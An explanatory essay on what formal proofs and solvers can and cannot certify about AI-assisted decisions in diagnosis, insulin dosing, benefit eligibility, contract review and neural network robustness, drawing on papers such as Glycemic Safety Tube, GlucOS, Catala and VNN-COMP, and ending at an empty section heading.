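- **Induction** generalizes from observed cases. If 95 of the last 100 patients with this pain and ECG had a blocked artery, most similar patients in future probably will too.
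- **Inference to the best explanation**, also called abduction, picks the hypothesis that best accounts for the findings. The doctor did this when diagnosing a heart attack.
- **Defeasible reasoning** is a broader category. It covers any reasoning whose conclusion is justified for now but could be overturned by new information, even if the original premises remain true. Induction and inference to the best explanation are both defeasible.

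New information can't overturn a deduction in this way. The conclusion is true whenever the premises are true, so adding a new fact to them doesn't change it. A new fact can only show that a premise is false, for example if the scan turns out to belong to another patient.

Defeasible arguments are easy to mistake for deductions. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how medical language models reason, gives an example of deduction about a patient with raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea. The example concludes that the patient has no brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, because a CT scan finds no bleeding or swelling. This is a deduction only with the added premise that every aneurysm causes bleeding or swelling visible on the scan. That premise is false, because an aneurysm that hasn't burst often causes neither.

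### Whether a proof can certify a diagnosis

These definitions lead to a simple argument against verifying diagnoses:

1. A proof certifies only that premises entail a conclusion.
2. Most diagnoses are not deductions from what doctors know.
3. So a proof cannot certify most diagnoses.

The first premise follows from what a proof is. The second allows for exceptions, such as organ-failure scores that a program can calculate from a patient's measurements, but there are fewer of these than one might expect. Even having had the appendix removed doesn't rule out appendicitis, because surgeons sometimes leave a stump that can become inflamed.

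Adding a rule such as "everyone with this pain and this ECG has a blocked artery" turns a diagnosis into a deduction. A solver would then prove that the man has a blocked artery, and would still prove it after the nurse's measurement. The rule that a blunted angle on an X-ray means fluid around the lung has the same flaw.

Adding "unless the aorta is torn" fixes one rule, but other conditions can also mimic a heart attack, and someone would have to list them all. The checker would then need facts that rule out each one for this patient, and nobody has those facts when he has just arrived. A system can mark the missing facts as unknown, as VerClin does, but then it can't prove the diagnosis.

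### Proving a probability

The best reply to this argument is that mathematics can also describe uncertainty. A system could prove how probable a disease is given the evidence, rather than prove that the patient has it.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of those who don't. Let s be the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the prevalence, which is the share of people tested who have the disease. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone with a positive result has it:

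sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The answer depends heavily on who takes the test:

| Of 10,000 people tested | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Positive results among them | 90 | 1,800 |
| Positive results among healthy people | 495 | 400 |
| Chance that a positive result means disease | 90 / 585 = 15% | 1,800 / 2,200 = 82% |

A proof assistant can confirm that the formula is correct for all possible values, but only studies of real patients can supply those values. Prevalence, for example, may be far higher in a specialist clinic than in a screening programme. If a hospital knows only that its prevalence is between 1% and 20%, a solver can prove that the chance of disease is between 15% and 82%. The guarantee is valid, but the range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to operate.

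The calculation may also rest on assumptions that are harder to notice. Suppose the prevalence is 1% and the patient tests positive twice. If the two tests err independently, the second positive result raises the chance of disease from 15% to 77%. But if the test reacts to a harmless substance in a healthy patient's blood, that patient will test positive every time. In the extreme case where repeating the test always gives the same result, the chance stays at 15%. The mathematics is correct in both cases, and the hospital needs data on repeated tests to know which one applies.

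Probability theory also handles the man with chest pain better than a fixed rule does. The probability of a blocked artery given only his pain and ECG is very high, and the nurse's measurement doesn't change that probability. But the doctor now needs the probability given the measurement as well. Both probabilities can be provably correct, but the doctor can't learn from either proof whether there is another fact worth checking.

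A proof can establish the probability of a disease from given figures, so the argument against verifying diagnoses is too broad. The guarantee is conditional on those figures, and whether they suit a particular patient remains a medical question.

### Patients' values and scientific assumptions

Even when the probabilities are correct, the right treatment depends on how the patient values the possible outcomes. An operation that restores full health in 95% of patients and kills the other 5% has an expected value of 0.95 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. A patient who rates life with the untreated condition at 0.8 should choose the operation, and one who rates it at 0.98 should refuse.

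A solver can prove both recommendations from these ratings, but it can't determine how a patient feels about living with the condition. The method also assumes that patients want the highest expected value. Someone who wants above all to be alive for a daughter's wedding next month may rationally refuse the operation, even with a rating of 0.8.

Scientific claims also depend on assumptions that need evidence. If the body removes a drug at a rate proportional to its concentration, the concentration provably halves at regular intervals. With a half-life of four hours, an eighth of the drug remains after twelve. A proof assistant can check this derivation, but blood samples are needed to find out whether a particular drug behaves this way. Alcohol mostly doesn't, because the body clears it at a nearly constant rate. Doubling the amount of alcohol therefore roughly doubles the time needed to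 clear it, whereas doubling the dose of a drug with a four-hour half-life adds only four hours to the time it takes to fall to a given level.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Equations like these are a simple case of what AI safety researchers call a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI systems around such models, an approach they named "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components, which for an automatic insulin pump might look like this:

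- The **world model** describes how insulin and meals change the patient's blood glucose.
- The **safety specification** requires glucose to stay within a safe range.
- The **verifier** produces a proof that the pump's controller meets the specification in the world model, and others can check this proof.

The guarantee may also be a bound on the probability of harm. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes a law banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as existing law bans the sale of drugs that lack them. But the bounds for drugs come mainly from trials on patients, not from proofs about a model of the body.

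Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon prove strong guarantees about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

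Dickson considers the human body far harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life, which was about the limit at the time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A precise simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, users would need to inspect their own machine to confirm it matches the one in the proof.

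In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers must then argue that the model is accurate instead of arguing that their system is safe. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits on specifying correct behaviour fundamental. One of the paper's results is that even simple forms of AI self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This matters less in practice than it may seem, because solvers routinely handle many NP-complete problems.

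One reply from defenders of the approach, made in a comment on Dickson's post, is that he attacks a straw man, because nobody needs to simulate a whole body to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens. This is fair for narrow specifications. In medicine, too, a proof that a pump never exceeds its maximum rate needs no model of the body. But Dickson also quotes the proposal's much broader aim of keeping the "risk of harmful applications" of synthesized DNA below a set limit, which does depend on how DNA affects people.

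Another reply is that engineers already build safe bridges using approximate models, because they know where the models apply. But engineers also choose the materials and add safety margins, such as making a bridge twice as strong as necessary. This is harder to do with patients, who can't safely receive twice the insulin they need.

Defenders also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching it to a safe mode if the world stops matching the model. How well this works depends on how often the model fails and whether a safe mode exists. Research on insulin delivery offers some evidence on both.

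### A proof about blood glucose

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin of their own. Automated systems measure their glucose with a sensor under the skin and adjust an insulin pump. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, designed a controller for such a system and proved that it keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. (They are not the group behind the X-ray checker.) Their world model is the Bergman minimal model, which has three equations:

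- dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + G₀) + D
- dX/dt = −p·X + q·I
- dI/dt = −n·(I + I₀) + u/V

Here G is how far the patient's glucose is above its normal level G₀, and I is how far insulin in the blood is above its normal level I₀. X is the strength of insulin's effect on glucose, and it lags behind the insulin level. D is glucose from food, and u is the pump rate. The other letters are constants that vary between patients, apart from V, the volume in which insulin spreads.

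The controller calculates a target insulin effect, then the insulin level needed for that effect, and then the pump rate needed for that level. The target effect is zero when glucose is at or below 125 mg/dL and reaches its maximum at 180 mg/dL.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose glucose rises to 180 for the first time. It can't be falling at that moment. But the controller is already commanding the maximum effect, and if this removes glucose faster than any permitted meal can add it, glucose must be falling. So glucose never reaches 180. The proof covers all future times without simulating them or modeling individual cells. Dickson's figures about cells and atoms therefore don't rule out proofs about the body, although such proofs apply only to the simplified model.

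The lower limit is harder to guarantee because a pump can't remove insulin. For a patient with a normal level of 80 mg/dL, the model's average values imply that at 70 the body raises glucose by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL a minute. Insulin still active lowers it by 70X. Glucose is therefore certain to recover only if X is below 0.28 / 70 = 0.004 per minute. The theorem requires the controller's settings to guarantee this, along with five similar conditions.

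The theorem applies to every patient whose constants lie within known ranges and whose meals stay below a known limit. It also assumes that errors in estimating G, X and I stay within fixed bounds, which Singh and colleagues set at three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of them will exceed these bounds. With a reading every five minutes, that would happen about five times a week for each quantity. One such error needn't cause harm, but it would violate the theorem's assumption. The proof is an ordinary written one that no proof assistant has checked.

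In simulations based on the same three equations, the controller kept glucose in range 100% of the time, including in 300 runs with varied patient constants and meals. A standard controller without such a proof also kept glucose in range throughout for both patients used in the comparison.

The researchers then tried their controller in a more realistic simulator with 13 variables instead of three. For six virtual patients eating three meals a day, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time on average, which leaves about an hour and a half a day above 180. Three of the six went slightly above range even without eating. None fell below 70. The average is well above the clinical target of 70% but short of the 100% that the theorem guarantees for the three-variable model. The proof doesn't carry over to the larger model, and Singh and colleagues describe extending it as an open problem. They also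 haven't yet included the delays of a real system, in which insulin takes time to absorb from under the skin and sensor readings lag.

### When the body departs from the model

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let patients use any machine-learning model to predict their insulin needs, even a faulty or malicious one. It limits what the model can do instead of verifying it. A simple controller calculates a dose from recent sensor readings and past insulin, and the learned model may give at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than the controller would.

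The researchers tested this limit on 21 virtual patients by making the learned model output ten times the right dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was never in range, and the overdose would probably have killed them. With it, their glucose was in range 78% of the time, compared with 88% when the model worked normally.

To check the code that controls dosing, the researchers translated it into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They found nine bugs, none in the core algorithms. The bugs were in parts that seemed less critical, such as user settings, but subtly affected the algorithms. People translated the corrected code back into the app's own language by hand, so the proof applies to the app only if that translation is correct.

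The proof also distinguishes the patient's true glucose from the sensor reading. In the Dafny version, the true value is a "ghost variable", which exists only for the proof because the running app cannot access it. The researchers assumed that the two values differ by no more than the error the sensor's manufacturer states.

The system also checks the model against the world while it runs, as defenders of guaranteed safe AI recommend. The researchers call this check a "biological invariant". If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than the calculations predict, the app stops delivering insulin. If this lasts over two hours, the app alerts the user and hands over control.

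Over 90 days, the invariant failed for one user 9.0% of the time. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the app never had to hand over control. In the one week that the researchers reviewed with the user, exercise had caused all five of the longer episodes. Venugopalan and colleagues also report having proved the invariant, presumably for a body that responds to insulin as the calculations expect, but a body doesn't respond that way during exercise.

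These figures give the defenders some support. The model was often wrong, but the monitor detected this and the app responded. However, the figures come from a single user, and stopping insulin is safe only for a while. Although an overdose can kill faster, within hours, too little insulin can still kill within days.

### Checking plausibility instead

Insulin delivery has a few measurable quantities and a clear goal, but most diagnoses have neither. Some recent systems therefore check whether diagnostic reasoning is plausible, without trying to prove that the diagnosis is correct.

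In *MERLIN-DDx*, Frick, Fast and colleagues (2026) used such checks to produce training data for language models. Clinical notes usually record doctors' conclusions but not their reasoning, so the researchers had language models write the missing reasoning for 10,400 hospital admissions. A program then scored each stage of the reasoning against WikiDoc, an online medical encyclopedia, or the patient's recorded diagnoses.

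At the first stage, a model lists the patient's symptoms. The program compares them with the n symptoms that WikiDoc marks as present or absent in the confirmed disease, adding a point for each match and subtracting one for each contradiction to get a total, t. The score is (t + n) / 2n, and the list passes at 0.60 or above. For a disease with ten such symptoms, a list that matches two and omits the other eight gets (2 + 10) / 20 = 0.60 and passes. At the next stage, the reasoning passes if it ranks the confirmed disease first or second, whatever the reasons given.

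Frick and colleagues state that a pass means agreement with the reference, not clinical correctness. Clinicians confirmed the reference diagnosis in 77% of the cases they reviewed. They also found that the checks did not improve the quality of the written explanations. Even so, models trained on this material predicted diagnosis codes better than models trained on the same cases without the reasoning, scoring 1.7 to 6.9 points higher on a measure that gives rare and common codes equal weight. But the checks use the patient's final diagnosis, so they can't be applied while doctors are still looking for it.

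*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) checks a model's diagnosis against a profile of the disease, which lists what a doctor should do before settling on it. If a model suggests a blood clot in the lung, for example, it should consider imaging and other causes of breathlessness. The software marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. Unlike the X-ray checker, it marks an obligation as unresolved when information is missing.

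A similar profile for heart attacks could list a torn aorta as a condition to rule out. The man's diagnosis would then have stayed unresolved until someone compared his arms. Listing such conditions is a sensible way to handle defeasible reasoning because it directs attention to the facts most likely to overturn the conclusion.

Cao and Chen built their profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease, and physicians reviewed them. Cao and Chen tested the system on 188 complex cases, revealing each in three stages so a model could revise its diagnosis as new results arrived. They treat the obligations as defaults rather than fixed rules because real cases involve vague symptoms, incomplete evidence and exceptions that are hard to encode.

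A diagnosis can meet every obligation and still be wrong, for instance if the profile leaves out the patient's disease. Like the X-ray checker, the software relies on the model's own description of the images.

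## Decisions governed by written rules: tax, benefits and finance

Medical guidelines summarize evidence about what usually helps, so a doctor can follow one exactly and still give a patient the wrong treatment. Tax and benefit rules, however, define the correct decision. If a benefit is open only to people who live alone on no more than $1,400 a month, someone with $1,410 doesn't qualify, however much they need the money.

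A medical guideline can give the wrong answer even when it is applied correctly, and doctors have evidence of this if patients treated according to it keep getting worse. A correctly calculated tax is still owed even if it leaves people unable to pay their rent, though that is a reason to change the law. An eligibility decision, unlike most diagnoses, can therefore be a true deduction from the law and the facts.

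### Legislation as a program

Statutes usually state a general rule and scatter its exceptions over later articles. Catala, a programming language that computer scientists developed with lawyers, copies this structure. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, explain it with a simplified income tax:

- general rule: the tax rate is 20%
- exception: households earning $10,000 or less pay 10%
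- exception: households with three or more children pay 15%

If only one exception applies, it replaces the general rule. If both apply, as for a family with three children and an income of $9,000, the program reports a conflict. In an ordinary program, the family's rate might depend on which exception the programmer wrote first.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) used the programming language Catala to encode French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. They then compared their program with OpenFisca, the open-source code behind the official benefits simulator. OpenFisca's code left out an exception under which the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The researchers found the error without a solver, by reading the code closely after working through every article themselves. OpenFisca's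 developers then fixed it.

Goutagny and colleagues automated the search for conflicts within the law. Their tool runs a Catala program on one household, records the conditions that led to the result, and uses the solver Z3 to find a household that would take a different path through the program. For French rental housing benefits, it generated 186,390 test cases in under seven hours and found one conflict. Separate provisions cover people who share a flat and people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. The authorities considered the case unlikely and offered no interpretation, so the conflict remains unresolved.

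Dates can be ambiguous too. Someone born on 29 February turns 18 in a year without that date, and a statute may not specify whether 28 February or 1 March counts. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) added a check to Catala that tries to prove a result is the same whichever way the program rounds dates.

Lawyers still have to confirm that the code matches the law. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students a Catala version of part of the US tax code, in which they had replaced a "≤" with a "≥". Seven students were willing to certify the code, and only two of them spotted the error. The researchers find this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students didn't know US tax law. But five students were willing to certify a rule without noticing its reversed comparison, so readable code still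 needs testing.

### Checking a decision to stop food assistance

When a US agency refuses or stops a benefit, it has to explain why. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, check such explanations against the law. They first released their system in December 2025 and applied it to CalFresh, California's version of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. It works in four stages:

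1. Software extracts terms such as "gross income" and "household size" from the CalFresh regulations to build a fixed vocabulary.
2. OpenAI's model o1 translates each provision into a logical rule that uses this vocabulary. The software stores the rule with its legal citation.
3. For each case, o1 translates the agency's explanation in the same way, and software extracts the facts from the record of an appeal hearing.
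4. An SMT solver tests whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules with their citations.

In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month at a shop and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. Let G stand for his gross income, L for the limit for one person and E for "the applicant is eligible". The core of the check is then:

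- rule: if G > L, then not E
- facts: G = 2,678.41 and L = 2,082
- decision: not E

All of these can be true together, so the solver returned "satisfiable". When the researchers changed the decision to E, it returned "unsatisfiable" and identified the income rule as the source of the conflict.

They tested 50 appeal cases this way, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, using both the real decision and its opposite for each case. The solver gave the expected verdict about 98% of the time. It was less accurate at naming the relevant provisions. On a scale where 1 means it named every relevant provision and no others, it scored from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

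The test was easy, because a letter that approves an application on the grounds that the applicant earns too much is obviously wrong. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that their method reveals violations in explanations that look complete to human readers. To show this, they would need to test it on real letters with subtler defects.

A "satisfiable" result also proves little, because it means only that the decision is consistent with the rules. If the man's income had been $1,000, the rule above would not have applied to him, so nothing in these three lines would have contradicted a refusal. Checking the reversed decision is a much better test. As with the X-ray checker, if the reversed decision contradicts the rules, the refusal must follow from them. The researchers reversed decisions only to create test cases, but an agency could run the same check on every refusal before sending the letter.

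The man's hearing record also shows gaps in the encoded rule. The gross income limit doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member, but the published formula has no such exception. The record also lists two limits for one person, $1,354 and $2,082, and the higher one applies only to households with a particular legal status. The man's income was above both, but for someone with $1,700 a month, whether they met the limit would depend on that status, which isn't in the formula.

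### Terms and facts that the law leaves open

CalFresh counts only income that the recipient can "reasonably anticipate". The man told the hearing that his unemployment benefit might end that month. Without it, his income would have been $728.11, far below both limits, so his future eligibility depended on a forecast. The formal version of his case includes the unemployment benefit in his total income, which means someone had already decided to count it.

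The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles and toy cars. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes an AI system that gives different guarantees for clear and doubtful cases. For a filing deadline, it would prove the result from the encoded rules. For an open-textured question, it would prove only that the argument addresses every required factor in the right order, with valid steps between them. In a dispute over whether the US Congress may regulate an activity, for example, the system would check that the argument addresses whether the activity is "economic", but a language model would supply the answer. Heydari and Leowald haven't yet compared the design with existing legal AI.

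They expect the doubtful area to shrink as courts decide more cases, which is plausible. But one of their examples shows that precedent can mislead a checker. A US appeals court considered it settled by an earlier ruling that a dredge was not a "vessel". The Supreme Court reversed that decision, so a system that had encoded the earlier ruling would have proved the wrong answer.

Discretion also limits what a proof can establish. If a statute allows an agency to waive a repayment, the agency complies with the statute whether it waives the repayment or demands it. A solver can prove that the agency acted within its powers, but not that it made the better choice.

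When facts are disputed, a solver can show whether the dispute affects the outcome, though it can't determine who is telling the truth. If an applicant puts her income at $1,250 and the agency puts it at $1,350, she qualifies under a $1,400 limit either way. If the agency's figure is $1,450, someone has to examine the evidence.

Health insurance combines both kinds of rule. Suppose a plan pays for a back operation if the patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy and the operation is "medically necessary". Records can show whether the physiotherapy took place, but deciding medical necessity raises the same problems as diagnosis. The insurer could replace the phrase with a list of measurable criteria, and a solver could then prove that the contract doesn't cover a given operation. The patient might still need the operation, because the criteria are only evidence of medical need. A proof that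 the plan doesn't cover an operation should therefore never appear in a patient's file as a finding that the operation is unnecessary.

### A financial assistant and a contract reviewer

Companies also want to check AI systems against accounting standards and their own policies. Two recent systems use formal rules, but only one has a solver apply them.

*VERAFI* ("Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence"; Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) presents an assistant that answers questions about companies' financial reports. It retrieves three relevant passages from the reports and gives them to Claude Sonnet 4, which can also use a calculator, run Python code and search the web. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, the service that translates policies into logic, supplied more than 80 formal rules. One defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets.

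No solver checks VERAFI's answers against these rules. The published algorithm pastes plain-English versions of them into the model's instructions and asks the model to check its own work. The calculator and Python do the arithmetic exactly, but Claude chooses which numbers to use and decides whether the answer complies with the rules. Another language model then judged whether the answers were correct:

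| System | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 52.4% |
| With calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| With the formal rules as well | 94.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the tools. The gain of 4.3 percentage points from the rules may be due to chance, because the test seems to have been very small. The rates at which different search methods found a relevant passage, such as 61.9% and 38.1%, match 13 and 8 questions out of 21. In a test of that size, a gain of 4.3 points is less than one question.

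*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), by contrast, uses Z3 to reach each verdict when checking confidentiality agreements against a company's policy. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules and a list of true-or-false questions. For each new contract, a model answers the questions from the relevant clauses, and Z3 applies the rules to the answers. For example, one rule flags a contract that protects written information without requiring anyone to mark it as confidential. The model judges whether the contract contains such a requirement, and Z3 uses the model's answers to determine whether to flag the contract.

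The researchers tested 95 policy guidelines on five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions for comparison with those of the company's legal team. The counts in this table are estimates from their published rates:

| Method | Violations found, of 64 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | about 46 | more than 90 | 75.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with PolicyGuard | about 54 | about 20 | 93.4% |

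GPT-4.1 alone raised so many false alarms that it was less accurate than a system that never flags anything. PolicyGuard did much better, and 97% of its decisions were the same in all ten repeated runs. Part of the improvement came from stating the policy more clearly. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 84.4% when it had the refined rules along with the original policy, but no solver.

The system treats a safeguard as absent if the model doesn't find it in the text. This assumption is safer for contracts than for chest X-ray reports, because a signed contract is supposed to contain all its terms. However, the model receives only the clauses that the software retrieves, so it can miss a safeguard elsewhere in the contract.

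In one case, PolicyGuard correctly flagged a clause, but the company's lawyers decided that the clause needed no action in that contract. They recorded an exception and left the rule unchanged. Even a correctly applied policy may therefore not determine what the company should do.

### A valid refusal based on the wrong pay period

The best candidates for certification are decisions that depend only on definite terms and recorded facts, such as whether a filing met its deadline, how much tax is due on an agreed income, or whether someone is eligible under a fixed limit. Lawyers must also have checked the encoded rule and its exceptions. Even then, a proof does not show that the recorded facts are correct.

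Suppose a woman who lives alone applies for the benefit with the $1,400 limit. She earns $600 every two weeks, or $1,300 a month (600 × 26 / 12), so she qualifies. A caseworker enters the $600 as weekly pay. The software calculates $2,600 a month (600 × 52 / 12), and the solver proves that she is ineligible. The software applies the rule correctly to the wrong income, so the agency refuses someone who is entitled to the benefit.

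The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports that overpayments and underpayments in SNAP came to 10.62% of benefits in the 2025 fiscal year. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) distinguishes errors that can be detected from the case file from those that can't. An AI reviewer could notice that the woman's pay slip covers two weeks, but not that an applicant has an unmentioned second job, because nothing in the file would contradict the stated income.

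Chohlas-Wood simulated how much this matters for 27 US states and other jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more, the level at which states will have to start sharing the cost of benefits. If AI flagged 80% of the errors visible in the files and staff checked the flags, 19 of the 27 would fall below 6%. If it also detected unreported and withheld information, all 27 would. The detection rates are assumed, because nobody has yet tested such a reviewer on real case files.

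A decision can also break a rule even when the payment is correct. In April 2026, the Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, described a case that reviewers counted as an error only because a form lacked the landlord's phone number (FRAC). A formal check of the paperwork rules would also have rejected that case.

A system can also follow the rules and still be unfair. A solver would apply a $1,400 limit as correctly as a $400 one, and the choice between them is political. Official accuracy figures can't establish fairness either. APHSA (2026), an association of US human services agencies, points out that the SNAP error rate doesn't measure denied applications. A state could therefore report very accurate payments while wrongly denying people like the woman whose pay was misrecorded.

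## Verifying the neural network and the reasoning behind its answers

A solver can check one benefit decision against the encoded law, but the agency has to repeat the check for every applicant. A proof about the AI model itself could in principle cover every answer it gives. Researchers have proved properties of neural networks, but mostly of small ones, and the properties are much narrower than "gives correct answers". The reasoning steps a model writes before answering are not a substitute for such a proof, because they may not be what produced the answer.

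### Robustness around one input

A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In a common design called ReLU, the neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which make up most of the network's parameters and normally stay fixed afterwards.

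Researchers most often try to prove that a network is locally robust. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) define a network as locally robust at a correctly classified input if it gives the same class to every input within a distance ε. Distance is usually measured as the largest change to any single number in the input. In an X-ray, every pixel could then become brighter or darker by up to ε, in any combination, without changing the network's diagnosis.

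A robustness proof covers a huge number of images, but all of them are close to the original. If the network misclassified the original, the same kind of proof can show that it misclassifies all the others too. A network that classifies every patient as healthy is perfectly robust. Robustness also isn't always desirable, because an early tumour may change only a few pixels but should still change the diagnosis.

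### An example with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network takes two blood test results, x and y, on an arbitrary scale, and raises an alarm if a score s is above 4:

- first neuron: h₁ = max(0, x + y)
- second neuron: h₂ = max(0, x − y)
- score: s = h₁ + h₂

For a patient with x = 3 and y = 1, the neurons output 4 and 2, so the score is 6 and the alarm sounds. The laboratory wants to know whether an error of up to ε in each result could prevent the alarm from sounding.

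The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. If ε is 0.4, x lies between 2.6 and 3.4, and y between 0.6 and 1.4. The first neuron's output is then at least 3.2 and the second's at least 1.2, so the score is at least 4.4. This proves that the alarm sounds for every input in these ranges.

| Largest error, ε | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lowest score by interval bounds | True lowest score |
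|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 to 5.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 to 6.4 | 0 to 4.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

If ε is 0.6, the alarm still always sounds, but interval bounds can't prove it. They add the lowest h₁, which requires a low y, to the lowest h₂, which requires a high y, although no patient has a low and a high y at once. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes", though it finds that such methods work well in practice. A more precise method keeps x and y in the formula. Both neurons always have positive sums here, so s = (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is at least 4.8.

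If ε is 1.2, x − y may be negative, so the second neuron may output zero. An exact solver splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign of x − y, and uses linear arithmetic in each. It finds the counterexample x = 1.8 and y = 1, which gives a score of 3.6 and does not trigger the alarm.

A network with 300 neurons could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although solvers can usually rule out most of them in large groups. Exact solvers always reach an answer given enough time. Approximate solvers, which rely on bounds alone, are faster but return "unknown" when the bounds are too loose. Bounds tend to loosen with every layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds in parts of a network, the final bounds changed by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

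### The size of network that solvers can handle

In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an SMT solver adapted to ReLU networks. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. One property requires that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching.

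Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now solved all 186 of these problems, with a limit of under two minutes for each. The overall winner of the July 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines tight bounds with splitting into cases. These are some of its results:

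| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems, for example, are easier because they allow just one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because their calculations are more complex. The benchmark's designers therefore made their two vision transformers unusually small. They also left out images that a simple method could already handle. The proofs allow each pixel to change by one brightness step out of 255. The two transformers classify only about 60% of unchanged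 images correctly.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained this way classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and for 66.0% it was both correct and provably robust to changes of two brightness steps. For a network of the same design trained for changes of eight steps, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that robustness can also vary greatly between networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training. A hospital that retrains a network therefore can't assume that the old result still holds.

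None of the competition's benchmarks uses medical images, which can be much larger. A network that takes a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel X-ray has about seven times as many inputs as VGG-16. The only benchmark with inputs that large comes from aerospace. The tools found counterexamples for all six of its problems, so it is no evidence that they could prove a property of such a network.

Medical language models are even larger. MedGemma-27B, which wrote chest X-ray reports in the tests described earlier, has 27 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as VGG-16 and 350,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

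GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and represents each token as a list of numbers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to certify that GPT-2 would still choose the same next token if all the numbers representing the input changed slightly. They succeeded for 98% of 50 text samples at the smallest change they tried, 92% at twice that change and 40% at four times.

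The largest of these changes was only about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. They also rely partly on an estimate from 20 random samples, which the researchers doubled for safety. When they had multiplied it by only 1.5, the method certified two cases in which an attack then changed the next token. The certificates are therefore good evidence of robustness but not proof, and each covers one token of an answer that may contain hundreds.

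### Errors in the verification tools

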